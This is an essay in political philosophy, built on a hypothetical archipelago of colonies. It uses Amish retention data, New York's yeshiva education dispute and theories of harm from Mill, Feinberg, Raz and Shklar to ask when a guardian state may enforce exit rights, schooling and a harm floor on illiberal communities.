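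A basic-skills mandate would give parents that standard in advance. The Amish in *Yoder* accepted eight years of school because their children had to read the Bible, farm well and deal with outsiders. Some other groups, including a number of Hasidic schools in New York, have resisted even this much. Still, an examiner can test a child's reading without knowing what her parents believe or how they talk to her at home.

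An information mandate takes less of a child's time but is more likely to upset her parents. The guardian can still easily justify it from the exit right, as Meliha's case shows, because the guardian only has to want children to know that they will be free to leave. It can keep to that purpose with a short, factual class that doesn't rank the islands and comes late enough for children to understand it.

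Education for autonomy needs a further reason, and its success is much harder to check. In *Mozert*, Judge Cornelia Kennedy thought the schools had a compelling interest in teaching children to form their own judgements on controversial subjects, even where their parents believed the Bible had settled the matter. Boggs replied that the school board could not say how anyone would measure this. The board's own lawyer asked an expert whether the families' children, who were getting good grades, must be learning what the state wanted, and the expert said it was very difficult to know. A guardian would have the same trouble in Christiantopia. A girl who has thought hard about her parents' faith and kept it may give an examiner the same answers as one who has never questioned it. To tell them apart, the guardian would have to find out what happens at home when each girl expresses a doubt.

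## Do exit and schooling guarantees change illiberal communities?

Christiantopia's elders could grant that UniGov has respectable reasons for its embassy and its class, and still complain that the two are not neutral in their effects, because together they will empty the town within a century. Nobody has ever run an archipelago, so the evidence comes from strict communities inside ordinary states. The best known are the Amish, whose young people may leave, and the Hasidic Jews of New York, whose schools the state has tried to change.

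### A community that lets its teenagers look around

The Amish baptise adults, not infants, so a child of Amish parents does not yet belong to the church. At sixteen she enters *rumspringa*, a period of "running around" before baptism. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, describes teenagers who spend a year or more breaking Amish norms by trying cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music. Each then decides whether to be baptised. An Amish sixteen-year-old can therefore try another way of life instead of only hearing about it from a teacher like UniGov's.

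Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 85 per cent or more of people raised Amish join the church, and that the average family has five or more children. It estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish people in June 2026, including children, 32 per cent more than in 2017. The college's researchers base these estimates on an Amish almanac, reports in Amish newspapers, settlement directories and local informants. They count every group that travels by horse and buggy but exclude groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish.

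The demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff used church directories, which list a settlement's households with their births, marriages and deaths. According to *Study*, an Amish America blog post about their research, they used 71 directories covering about 90 per cent of the Amish, and their results mainly describe the years 2002 to 2011. Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, compared with 1.5 nationally, and that about 85 per cent of people born Amish stay Amish.

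In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff checked the number of births against a large government survey. The survey doesn't ask about religion, so they identified likely Amish households as those with people who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, had no telephone or farmed. Both sources gave just over six children per woman. The check covers only births, so the retention figure is less well supported.

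A community can evidently let its young people try the alternatives and still grow, but it is less clear that they choose freely. Amish children leave school at about fourteen, so a girl has already missed two years of lessons when she starts to look around. She mostly samples the leisure of other American teenagers, and she learns little from a summer of driving and drinking about training as a nurse and paying rent in Columbus. Amish churches shun people who break their baptismal vows but generally not those who never take them, so she faces the lightest penalty for leaving in her late teens, when she has the least money and experience.

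Mazie thinks the Amish case shows that two kinds of liberals are mistaken about the right to leave. Tolerant liberals, who would leave a group alone because its members can go, greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires. Liberals who care about autonomy ask for more, but don't appreciate how much a state would have to intervene to provide it. He concludes that the chance to leave is a bad test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a minority.

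This is a serious objection to a guardian that checks whether a colony's members can leave and then declares everything inside acceptable. It is a weaker objection to a guardian that enforces exit for the sake of people who want to go because, as Green argued, the right to leave can protect them without excusing how a community treats those who stay.

The retention rate of 85 per cent doesn't show which kind of community the Amish are, because it could reflect contented believers or people who can't imagine how they would make a living anywhere else. In the same research, Anderson and Thiehoff found only 154 outsiders who had joined the Amish in nearly a century, and Amish America reports that many of these converts later left. This is suggestive, because they had chosen the life more deliberately than anyone born into it, after trying another. Sandel might say that ties people grow up with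 hold better than ties they choose. But converts also have a familiar world to go back to and whatever schooling they got there, which people born Amish lack.

### The people who go

Anderson says that people who leave the Amish tend to stay close to Amish populations. One man who commented on the Amish America post wrote that he had joined a very strict Amish church in Ohio, which banned him more than twenty years ago over a disagreement about courtship. He now lives in Ecuador, still in almost the same way as the Amish.

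For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left convents, marriages, professions and other roles. Typically they began with doubts, looked for alternatives, reached a turning point and then had to form a new identity as someone who had left. A guardian can help people look for alternatives by giving them information, but it can do very little about the last stage, which may go on for years after they leave.

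Cohen (2022), in *What about Opting out of Liberalism?*, asks who should bear the burdens of leaving. A community that has harmed a member should probably help pay for her to leave, but no payment can remove the pain of losing her friends there. Cohen also opposes making a community change so that an unhappy member can stay in comfort. The member would be staying in a different community from the one she wanted to keep, and her neighbours would lose the community they liked.

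Stories of painful departures are weak evidence about how harsh a community is. Some people who leave unhappily would have been just as unhappy if they had stayed, and people who leave a suburb for a city also lose friends. Cohen raises a similar difficulty about figures for abuse among the Amish, which mean little without comparable figures for the surrounding society.

### How far retention can fall

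Even if UniGov's class and embassy persuade more young people to leave, whether the community survives also depends on how many children its members have. If each couple has *c* children and a share *r* of them stay, each couple is replaced by *c* × *r* members, so each generation is *c* × *r* / 2 times the size of the last.

| Children per couple | Share who stay | Size of each generation, relative to the last | What 1,000 people become after three generations |
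|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 | about 16,600 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.8 | about 5,800 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.275 | about 2,070 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.9 | about 730 |

The top row roughly describes the Amish. Their population grew by about 3 per cent a year between 2017 and 2026. At that rate, it would multiply by 2.55 in around thirty years, or about one generation, so the formula is crude but roughly consistent with Amish growth.

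A community shrinks once *r* falls below 2/*c*. With six children per couple, it can lose almost two-thirds of each generation and still maintain its numbers, while with three it can lose only a third. A fall in retention from 85 to 60 per cent would therefore slow the growth of a colony with six children per couple, but cause one with three to slowly die out. Family size has little to do with how harsh a colony is, so if Christiantopia's couples have six children each, it could keep growing under a guarantee that caused a gentler colony with three per couple to die out.

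The fall to 60 per cent is an assumption, since nobody has measured how an embassy or a class would affect retention. The formula also leaves out converts. The omission makes almost no difference for the Amish, but it would give the wrong picture of the Shakers, an American sect that forbids sex. They relied on converts and adopted children for new members, and have dwindled to a handful.

It also assumes that everyone who stays finds a spouse and that people leave before they have children. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* notes that a few Amish leave after baptism and that the rate of leaving varies by community. If a couple leaves with five small children, the church loses seven people. If boys leave much more often than girls, some of the girls who stay will find nobody to marry.

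The most doubtful assumption is that *c* and *r* stay fixed and don't affect each other. A girl who goes to school until she is eighteen may marry later and have fewer children even if she never thinks of leaving. Neighbors' attitudes may also affect births. *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson 2025) found a link between the two in Holmes County, Ohio, one of the largest Amish settlements. So UniGov's class could shrink Christiantopia even if it led nobody to go to the embassy.

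Once retention starts to fall, it may also keep falling, because each person who leaves can offer relatives a place to stay, which makes it easier for them to leave too. But if the doubters leave first, the parents of the next generation will be the most committed members, and their children may be more likely to stay.

### Secular lessons in New York

Hasidic Jews are strictly observant, and many of their schools, called yeshivas, give boys long days of religious study and few secular lessons. A New York law more than 130 years old requires private schools to teach at a level "substantially equivalent" to that of public schools. For most of that time, officials rarely found that a school had fallen short. The present dispute began with a group of former yeshiva students in 2015, according to Newsday.

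An eight-year investigation that ended in 2023 found that 18 of the 27 Hasidic schools it covered did not teach English, mathematics, science and social studies well enough, according to JNS's *NYC must say publicly how it decides if yeshivahs are complying*.

The Jewish Press (2026), which supports the yeshivas, points to very different results from the state's Regents examinations. In data it obtained for a 2018 investigation, yeshivas had 19 of the 20 best private-school results in English. Several in Brooklyn averaged in the high 80s and 90s, against 58.4 for public schools. The newspaper concedes that these scores may not represent every yeshiva, since only some give the exams. A school that teaches little English has little reason to enter its pupils for an English exam, so both sets of findings can be true. The exam results still show that a religious school can teach secular subjects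 very well.

The state wrote its first detailed rules in 2022. *Substantial Equivalency Law for Nonpublic Schools Amended* (Barclay and Schwartzott, 2025) explains that a private school's programme had to be comparable to a public school's and help pupils progress from grade to grade. A school could prove this through accreditation or approved tests, for example, or submit to a local review. Local authorities had until the end of June 2025 to judge every private school in their area (New York Focus, *New York’s Ultra-Orthodox Yeshivas Challenge New State Education Mandates*, 2025). The state could withhold money from any authority that refused.

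More than thirty yeshivas promised to carry on regardless. In February 2025 the state cut off public funding to two Brooklyn yeshivas that had ignored its requests to enter a remediation process, and told parents to make other arrangements for the next school year (JTA, *2 NYC yeshivas are not meeting standards and must effectively close*, 2025).

Legislators had already written a special standard for yeshivas in 2018, which the state's education department (NYSED) quotes on its page *Substantial Equivalency*. Officials must consider whether the curriculum as a whole "develops critical thinking skills". That sounds closer to education for autonomy than to a test of basic skills. But because the whole curriculum counts, a yeshiva can say that its boys learn to think critically by arguing over the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Burtt would probably agree, since she thinks children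 can learn to reason well within a faith. Boys could still finish school unable to write a letter in English, which is why the law also mentions English essays.

In May 2025 the legislature then added easier ways to comply, against the advice of the state's top education officials and under pressure from Orthodox leaders, according to WSHU's *Religious school reprieve from NY education standards* (2025). One option lets a school comply if enough pupils take a yearly test and the school uses the results to improve its teaching. Barclay and Schwartzott mention no pass mark for this option. Schools that want to use tests also get a phase-in period, during which the law treats them as compliant. JNS says the change delayed the deadline for yeshivas by more than seven years.

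In a ruling on the 2022 rules a month later, New York's highest court held that the state may judge whether a school meets the standard but can't close it or force pupils out, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Court Strikes Balance on Secular Standards, Religious Schools* (2025) explains. Parents must work out how to comply with the education law. *LEGAL SHOWDOWN*, from Yeshiva World News, which sides with the yeshivas, reports that a lower court then let schools the state had already failed use the new options and immediately count as compliant.

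Bloomberg Law's *NY Sued Over Rollback of Stricter Standards for Private Schools* (2025) describes a suit by four current or recent yeshiva students on behalf of 100,000 others. The students say the rollback denied them a sound basic education. Bloomberg Law's *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Could ‘Open Flood Gates,’ Judge Says* (2026) reports that at a hearing in April 2026 the judge, Katherine Levine, worried that applying this guarantee to private schools would let education officials do "whatever [they want]". Five days later, she suggested that her decision on whether to dismiss the case might depend on due process instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Hinges on Students’ Due Process Rights* (2026). In a separate case in November 2026, an appeals court ordered New York City to release records of how it interprets the standard. Yeshivas had faced inspections for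 years without seeing those records.

This is limited evidence about whether secular schooling weakens a strict community. The state never got the most resistant schools to teach the full set of subjects, so nobody can compare their pupils before and after. The yeshivas that do well in exams are imperfect evidence too, because many may belong to less secluded communities that were always more willing to teach English.

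The dispute does show that a community can get a guarantee changed before the guarantee affects its way of life. Orthodox leaders had influence in Albany because their followers vote in state elections. Christiantopia has no such influence over UniGov, so its elders would find it harder to weaken a schooling rule at the children's expense, but also harder to get rid of a bad one.

### When changing the children was the purpose

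Canada's residential schools show what a state with very wide powers over children can do. From the 1880s to the 1990s, the federal government funded boarding schools, mostly run by churches, that about 150,000 Indigenous children attended. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told Parliament in 1883 that a child at a school on a reserve might learn to read and write but would keep his parents' ways, so the government should remove children from their parents' influence. A 1920 law let officials compel attendance. Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Department of Indian Affairs, said that year that he meant to continue until the country had absorbed every Indian, which in the retention formula means an *r* of zero.

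Teachers punished children for speaking their own languages. Many children suffered physical or sexual abuse, and thousands died. In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the school system cultural genocide.

A visiting teacher with a map does nothing like this, and neither does an examiner who tests a girl's reading and sends her home. Canada also restricted exit for Indigenous people on Prairie reserves, who couldn't raise their children in their own way. From 1885, officials required them to get a pass before leaving, although no law authorised it.

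The justifications are uncomfortably similar, however. Canadian officials also said that they were giving children skills for a wider world, and that parents who objected were holding them back. Many of them probably believed it. A guardian's good intentions are therefore a poor safeguard, and what its officials may do matters more. A rule that children must learn to read is much less dangerous if officials can't take them from their families for failing to learn, or forbid them to speak their parents' language. If UniGov's child-rearing laws let it remove a child because her parents teach her the wrong things, Christiantopia would have good reason to compare those laws to Canada's.

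### What a head count leaves out

A community can grow quickly and still change a great deal. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes how the Amish grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to more than 200,000. As their numbers rose, they took up work other than farming, founded settlements in many new regions, and their subgroups became more different from one another. They changed largely because so many of their children stayed. A guardian that found the same changes on an island couldn't assume that its class had caused them.

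Any count of who has stayed also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. Elizabethtown College counts people as Amish if they travel by buggy, so its figures include a man who has given up farming to build kitchen cabinets for tourists but exclude a woman whose fellow church members drive cars, even if she prays as her great-grandmother did. A researcher who defined the Amish by farming would report that their way of life was in trouble, while one who defined them by adult baptism would report that more people had kept it.

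Amish people can also leave a church without leaving the Amish. The college counts 43 new settlements in a single year, and lists resolving church or leadership conflicts among the reasons for founding a settlement. A family that can't stand its bishop can move to another county and keep its faith. This may be part of why so many people stay. Christiantopia could try the same thing if its island had room for a second town.

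The right to leave can change the people who never use it, and may make them either more lenient or stricter. Elders who are afraid of losing the young may relax the dress code or let a girl finish school. Okin argues that groups listen to members who could plausibly leave, which gives some reason to expect this. But if everyone who wanted a gentler church has left, nobody remains to argue for one, and the church may get stricter.

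If the elders wanted to preserve the practices in the charter, they have a complaint about the gentler outcome, because they have lost something even though every family is still there. They can't blame UniGov for the whole loss, since their grandchildren might have changed the dress code anyway. The embassy may even have helped the elders if what they cared about was having a congregation in Christiantopia.

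## Can harm be defined without a view of the good life?

A harm floor looks easier to defend than an embassy or a class. Christiantopia's elders may want to stop their daughters from leaving, but they don't want to be killed or robbed, and neither do the atheists on the next island. If a guardian could define harm without first deciding how people ought to live, it could enforce the same list of prohibited harms on both islands and take neither side.

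Liberals who try to define harm without a view of the good life usually start from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that this lets the state stop a man from beating or robbing his neighbour, but not from smashing his own property, however much that offends others. Mill limited the principle to societies he considered civilised, and he was reluctant to let outsiders civilise anyone by force. He strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy but argued that other countries should leave the Mormons of Utah alone, provided they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members go. His position comes close to a guardian with an exit right and no harm floor.

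Mill never said exactly what harm is. He wrote that people must not injure "certain interests" of others, which ought to count as rights, but he didn't specify which interests these were. Joel Feinberg, who proposed the child's right to an open future, fills this gap at the start of his four-volume work on criminal law. *Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986) summarises his answer, which is that the law should count something as harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and violates her rights. A tennis player who loses a final suffers a setback, but her opponent doesn't violate her rights. A stranger who crosses her lawn at night and damages nothing violates her rights without setting back her interests. A thief who takes her racket does both, so the law may stop him.

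### Worse off in what way, and compared with what?

This definition depends on which interests count. On the widest view, people have an interest in getting whatever they want. The philosopher R. M. Hare held something like this. *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a chapter by C. L. Ten on The Victorian Web, shows that on this view a Jew who goes quietly about his day harms a Nazi who wants him dead, and the more fanatical the Nazi is, the greater the harm. Mill would reject this, since he thought that people who merely find someone's conduct foolish or wrong suffer no harm from it. So someone has to decide which desires to leave out.

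Feinberg tries to define harm without judging people's aims. He gives special importance to welfare interests, which are interests in what a person needs to pursue her further goals, whatever they are. A monk and a gambler, for example, both need a body that works. This is a promising basis for a harm floor, but it supports protecting health more clearly than protecting money. A Hutterite can pursue his goals without private savings, and he thinks they would get in the way.

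The elders would also add a soul at peace with God to the list, because they think no other goal is worth much without it. Plato similarly held that making someone a worse person harms her. Feinberg disagrees. He argues that becoming a worse person does not in itself make someone worse off, unless she already had an interest in having a good character. On his account, a daughter who has stopped caring about her soul loses nothing when she loses her faith, but the elders think her not caring is part of the damage.

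Feinberg also accepts that people can be harmed through what is done to someone else. If a mother has a stake in her daughter's character, anyone who corrupts the daughter harms the mother too. So an atheist who argues the daughter out of her religion has set back her parents' interests. Feinberg can still reply that the atheist did not harm the parents, because he violated none of their rights. That reply is plausible, but it relies on a view of what parents may demand of a grown child that the elders do not share.

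A setback also has to be measured against some baseline. In *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib sets out the main options. One can compare a person's condition after an action with her condition before it, or with the condition she would otherwise have been in. Or one can make no comparison and ask whether the action put her in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or disease.

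Tahzib thinks all of these definitions of harm give absurd results in some cases. Suppose a man buys a coffee for a friend and then drinks it himself. The friend is worse off than if he had given it to her, but he has hardly harmed her. Or suppose he breaks someone's leg just before another attacker would have broken both legs. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, but the man has obviously harmed him.

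How harm is defined matters a great deal for schooling. A girl who couldn't read at six and still can't at sixteen is no worse off than she was before. She is much worse off than if she had been educated, but by that measure her parents also harmed her by not paying for a violin teacher. And illiteracy doesn't hurt the way a disease does. A guardian who calls the missing reading lessons a harm and the missing violin lessons bad luck needs a view of what children ought to have.

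### Broken legs and moral fabric

Alexander designed the archipelago, which he describes on Slate Star Codex, to avoid choosing between two principles of harm. The strict one covers only violence and theft, while the loose one also covers indirect damage to society's moral fabric.

The strict principle would suit a guardian that wanted to interfere as little as possible, but it protects too little. A father who stops feeding his baby commits neither assault nor theft, so the principle doesn't forbid what he does. The principle also needs more interpretation than its examples suggest, because a guardian can't punish theft without a theory of who owns what. When the Interlake Colony expelled Hutterites without giving them a share of the farm, whether it robbed them depends on whether one accepts its rule that everything belongs to the colony.

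The loose principle leads to the endless disputes that Alexander wanted separate colonies to prevent. One person says that gay marriage will spread disease, and another says that religious schools will produce children who commit hate crimes. Both are claims about a chain of causes, and some claims like these may be true. Alexander thinks there is a lot of evidence that close, religious, uniform communities make people more trusting and less violent. If so, the elders could argue in good faith that one open atheist will eventually make the town somewhat less safe.

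Lord Devlin, an English judge, turned this kind of argument into a theory. A 1957 government report had recommended legalising homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, on the ground that some morality is not the law's business. Devlin replied that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may defend it by law, as it defends its government. On his view, one country may enforce monogamy and another polygamy. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, points out that Devlin was applying the harm principle, with society as the victim.

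The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that a society needs some shared morality but can survive a change from one morality to another. This answer works well for England but less well for Christiantopia, whose founders sailed there to live by a particular charter. If their grandchildren drop the charter, the town will survive, but it won't be the one the founders wanted. Even so, the elders would have to justify using force to preserve the founders' way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with apartheid South Africa, which might have lasted longer if it had enforced its racism more thoroughly, but had no right to do so.

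UniGov relies on a loose sense of harm when it lets a colony keep out its neighbours' broadcasts, since a sexist film injures nobody physically. It therefore protects a colony's culture against outsiders but not against a dissenting daughter. There is a decent reason for the difference, since the outsiders can show their films at home, while the daughter's whole life is in Christiantopia. But that is a judgement about whose claim matters more, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "harm".

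### Harm as less than a person is owed

Joseph Raz, who thinks people in modern societies need autonomy to live well, widened the idea of harm in a different direction. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, he says that people are harmed if they are worse off than they should be, even if they are no worse off than they were. Depriving someone of opportunities, or failing to provide ones she is owed, can therefore harm her. On this view, a colony that never teaches a girl to read harms her, and so does a government that leaves its citizens without an adequate range of valuable options.

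This solves the problem of the baseline by making it openly moral, but "harm" then no longer explains much. Suppose the elders ask why they must teach the girl, and the guardian says that not teaching her would harm her. They ask why, and the guardian says that children are owed an education. The second answer is the real reason, and the guardian could have given it at the start. Tahzib concludes that on this approach the harm principle is shorthand for a whole theory of what people owe one another.

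Raz thinks a state may pursue any sound moral goal, but should use coercion only to prevent harm, because coercion invades people's autonomy. Prison cuts a person off from work, family and much else, and even mild coercion can express contempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that every penalty invades autonomy. The footballer Jermaine Pennant played in England's top division while wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for drink-driving, and he plainly still had plenty of good options.

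If that objection is right, Raz's limit depends on how a guardian punishes. Burning a city destroys nearly every option its people had, so UniGov should do it only in response to something terrible, if ever. A small fine on a town council barely changes anyone's options, so a guardian that used only small fines could regulate far more.

### An empty vessel

In *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004), the American law professor Steven D. Smith argues for abandoning the principle. He describes it as an "empty vessel" into which people pour whatever values they already hold. His complaint is mainly about honesty, because someone who calls a practice harmful seems to report a fact and so avoids defending the values that make it count as harm. Law and Religion Forum's *On Mill's Influence on Constitutional Law* (2021) similarly accuses Mill of imposing a moralism while denying that it is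 one.

Feinberg had already admitted part of this. He called the harm principle alone "a mere empty receptacle" and added fifteen maxims to make it usable. These exclude, for example, trivial injuries and injuries a person consents to. He wrote that with those additions, the principle loses all semblance of "normative neutrality".

The harm principle can even be used to justify a theocracy. Tahzib describes a version in which people have an interest in eternal salvation and the government has a duty to protect that interest, so an inquisition that hunts heretics prevents harm. Thomas Aquinas reasoned in much this way. He argued that corrupting the faith, which gives life to the soul, is worse than forging money, and rulers in his day executed forgers. The Underground Thomist, a blog on natural law, traces versions of the harm principle back to Aquinas and Aristotle and criticizes Mill for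 presenting his own version as the only one.

Tahzib would exclude the inquisition by allowing only moral theories that are minimally plausible, or that keep to the spirit of the harm principle. But Christiantopia's elders think salvation is the most obvious interest anyone has.

A better reply to Smith is that the principle excludes some things no matter who defines harm. Riley (1991), in *One Very Simple Principle*, argues that Mill meant perceptible damage, such as physical injury, financial loss or ruined expectations. Distress is at best a sign that such damage may have occurred. A woman with a broken arm has a reason for distress that doesn't depend on her opinions, whereas a man upset by what his neighbours do in bed can point only to his own attitudes. McLeod draws a similar line between needs and attitudes. On either version, the Nazi who wants a Jew dead suffers no harm when the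 Jew goes on living, and most of the public disgust Devlin appeals to doesn't count as harm either.

The elders could answer that damnation is an injury and not a feeling. Riley's test excludes it because nobody can perceive it. That is a rule about evidence, and a guardian of many faiths has good reason to adopt one, because otherwise it would have to decide which religion is true before it could decide who had been hurt. But the rule gives full weight to injuries in this life and none to injuries in the next, which the elders would rank as worse.

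Ten suggests, drawing on Hart, that harm could instead mean breaking the rules a society needs to survive. Hart argued that any society needs rules against violence, some rules about property, and some way to make promises binding, because people are easy to injure, roughly equal in strength, only moderately kind and short of resources. Christiantopia needs such rules as much as its neighbours do. But Ten points out that a society needs only some set of property rules, and can survive even if its rules treat one group unfairly. The same is probably true of rules about violence, since a town that flogs its blasphemers can last for centuries.

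Nearly everyone can also agree, without any theory, that broken bones and stolen purses are harms. Tahzib objects that this agreement does not extend much further, since people disagree about whether harm includes offensive speech, corrupting someone's character or refusing an easy rescue. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a complete criminal code, but it matters less to a guardian, which needs only a short list of harms and can leave each colony to argue about the rest.

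### Eight practices

The table shows how short that list might be by applying four definitions of harm to particular practices. The definitions are force and theft, Feinberg's wrongful setbacks, Raz's idea of being worse off than one should be, and damage to the community as its own elders would judge it. In each row, the elders belong to a community that follows the custom. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since none of these writers judged this set of cases.

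| Practice | Force or theft | Wrongful setback to interests | Less than a person is owed | Damage to the community, as its elders see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing an adult who wants to live | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm, except perhaps as a punishment |
| Beating a child | Harm, unless parents have a right to use force | Harm if it injures her; disputed for a light smack | Harm if it injures or terrorises her | No harm if it is discipline |
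| Female genital cutting | Harm | Harm in all but perhaps the mildest forms | Harm, partly because it can remove sexual options | No harm; leaving her uncut may be one |
| Male circumcision | Harm | Disputed | Probably no harm | No harm; omitting it may be one |
| Refusing a child a life-saving blood transfusion | No harm | Harm | Harm | No harm; the transfusion may be one |
| Shunning | No harm | A setback, but usually not a wrong | Harm if it leaves her with no decent life | No harm; it protects the others |
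| Withholding schooling | No harm | Harm if she lacks basic skills | Harm | No harm; too much schooling may be one |
| Apostasy | No harm | No harm | No harm | The gravest harm |

Ordinary murder is the only act that all four definitions clearly condemn. They nearly agree on a beating that injures a child, but not on every slap. Sweden banned smacking in 1979, while many other countries still let parents smack their children, though hitting an adult the same way would be assault.

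We can distinguish female genital cutting from male circumcision by the damage they do, but not by the force test, because both involve cutting a child who hasn't consented. Female cutting ranges from a ritual prick to removing the external genitals and sewing the opening nearly shut, and the severe forms can cause lifelong pain and dangerous births. Male circumcision rarely causes comparable damage, and doctors disagree about its benefits. But a prick that removes nothing does less damage to a girl than circumcision does to a boy, and many countries ban the prick and allow circumcision. The amount of tissue removed doesn't explain that policy, though lawmakers can defend it by pointing to what the female custom implies about women, or to the risk that people will use a permitted prick to hide more severe cutting.

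In 2012, a court in Cologne held that circumcising a boy for religious reasons was a bodily injury. Jewish and Muslim groups protested, and by the end of the year the German parliament had passed a law allowing it. There had been no medical discovery in the meantime. The legislators had decided that the boy's membership in his family's religion, and that religion's standing in Germany, mattered more than the injury.

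A refused transfusion also raises the question of whether people can do harm by doing nothing. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes one reading of Mill on which the law may interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm, and another on which it may also make people help when this prevents harm. Feinberg argues that failing to act can sometimes cause harm, and that the law may require easy rescues. A parent's refusal is a much clearer case of harm than a stranger's failure to help, because parents have taken charge of the child and usually control whether a doctor can treat her.

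Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they read the Bible as forbidding them. Parents who refuse one for their child don't deny that a dead child has lost something, but they think obedience to God comes first. A guardian that orders the transfusion need not claim that the parents are wrong about God, only that they may not stake their child's life on being right. This puts her survival above their obedience, a ranking of values that the parents reject, though most people and most religions would accept it.

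Feinberg's and Raz's definitions of harm differ over shunning. In a town where everyone belongs to one congregation, many small refusals can together ruin a woman, even if each person has a right to refuse. For Feinberg, she is harmed only if someone wronged her, and perhaps no one did. Raz considers what kind of life is still open to her, so he can count the result as harm, but he then has trouble saying who should be stopped.

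Accounts of harm differ most sharply over apostasy. To the elders, an apostate who persuades others may do more damage than a murderer, because the murderer's victims can still go to heaven. On the other accounts, the apostate does no harm. A guardian that protects the apostate must either reject the elders' belief or refuse to act on it, and political liberals recommend the second. They can do that without calling the belief false, but they can't give it the weight in public decisions that a true belief about eternal suffering would deserve.

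### Cruelty as the floor

Some political theorists would base the harm floor on cruelty, which seems to need no view of the good life. Judith Shklar argued in "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) that liberals can start from the worst evil instead of the highest good. She thought everybody knows that evil, which is cruelty and the fear it creates. By cruelty she meant a stronger person deliberately inflicting pain, mainly physical and secondarily emotional, on a weaker one to achieve something.

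This floor would stop Christiantopia from flogging the daughter, and it would also forbid beating a child to terrify her. It does much less for a child who needs a blood transfusion, because her parents, who may be praying at her bedside, are not being cruel. It also doesn't cover withheld schooling. Genital cutting is harder to classify, since mothers who arrange it often want to make their daughters marriageable, and a guardian that called them cruel would misdescribe them even if it was right to stop them.

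In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), Shklar acknowledged that putting cruelty first among the vices means setting aside sin as revealed religion understands it, because a sin is an offence against God and cruelty is an offence against another creature. The elders can agree that cruelty is very bad and still think blasphemy is worse, but they would then be rejecting the ranking on which the floor depends.

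Jacob Levy's *The Multiculturalism of Fear* (2000) applies Shklar's approach to ethnic and cultural groups. Levy is concerned with cruelty, humiliation and political violence, by states against minorities and within minorities. The approach doesn't require anyone to celebrate cultural membership or personal autonomy, so it suits a guardian better than most liberal theories do. But adding humiliation makes the harm floor harder to apply, because what humiliates a person depends on what an act means where she lives. For example, a public confession of sin might be degrading in one town and a relief in another.

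Michael Walzer, the American political theorist, thought that people with very different moralities might agree on a few prohibitions, such as those against murder, torture and tyranny. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about how Czechs would run a health service, but he understood at once what they were marching against. He thought that people start with a full morality and find the overlap with others when a crisis makes them look for it, rather than starting with a shared minimum to which each culture adds its own details.

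That account plausibly explains how Christians and atheists could come to condemn the same massacre. It is less useful to a guardian interpreting "tyranny", because the daughter may use that word for the elders' rule, while the elders use it for UniGov's.

Green, in *Rights of Exit*, finds a motive missing from Kukathas's ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". Freedom of conscience could supply part of it. Torture can make people deny what they believe, so a ban on torturing heretics would follow from respect for conscience. But a town that flogs a thief isn't trying to change his religion, and he may sincerely agree that thieves deserve flogging. To forbid that flogging, Kukathas needs a belief about what nobody should do to a human body, and his theory was supposed to work without such beliefs.

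The phrase can also cover more than a community expects. The European Convention on Human Rights contains nearly the same words, and in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) the European Court of Human Rights applied them to a punishment on the Isle of Man. A juvenile court there had sentenced a fifteen-year-old to three strokes of the birch for assault. The island's government argued that most residents didn't consider birching degrading. The judges found it degrading anyway, and took account of the penal standards that other European states had come to accept. The decision may well have been right, but it shows that a community can accept a ban on degrading treatment and learn years later that the ban covers one of its ordinary punishments.

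### When the victim agrees

Perhaps a guardian could avoid these arguments by asking the people concerned. Feinberg's maxim about consent works this way, and so does Roko's proposed rule for private utopias, which forbids only *unwanted* torture. The guardian would then have no grounds to interfere with a monk who whips himself or an adult who asks her church to punish her.

In the forum discussion of that proposal, Roko considers a man who fills his private world with artificial women designed to be content as his concubines. They consent, and they might protest if someone prevented their existence. Roko still thinks their situation may be a kind of consensual harm, since it is far from the best life they could have. Roko concedes that there isn't "a neat boundary here", but suggests that informed consent is the neatest one available, perhaps with a check on how much of a person's life is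 miserable.

A commenter, Thomas Cederborg, described a worse case, in which someone could design a mind that sincerely believes it has a duty to exist, gladly agrees to be created, and then suffers terribly because of its own nature. Nobody tortures it, so the rule against unwanted torture doesn't apply.

A community forms the people whose consent it later relies on. Fatima, the contented wife in Kukathas's village, would tell a guardian that nobody harms her. If the guardian accepts her answer, it also accepts whatever the village did to produce it. If it asks whether she knows enough to judge, it has to decide how much a person must know about other lives before her agreement counts, and the village would require much less than a liberal would. Checking for misery doesn't settle the matter either, because it would miss a cheerful woman who has never learned to read and flag a hermit who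 fasts, sleeps on stone and wouldn't exchange his life for any other.

### Shared values and neutral ones

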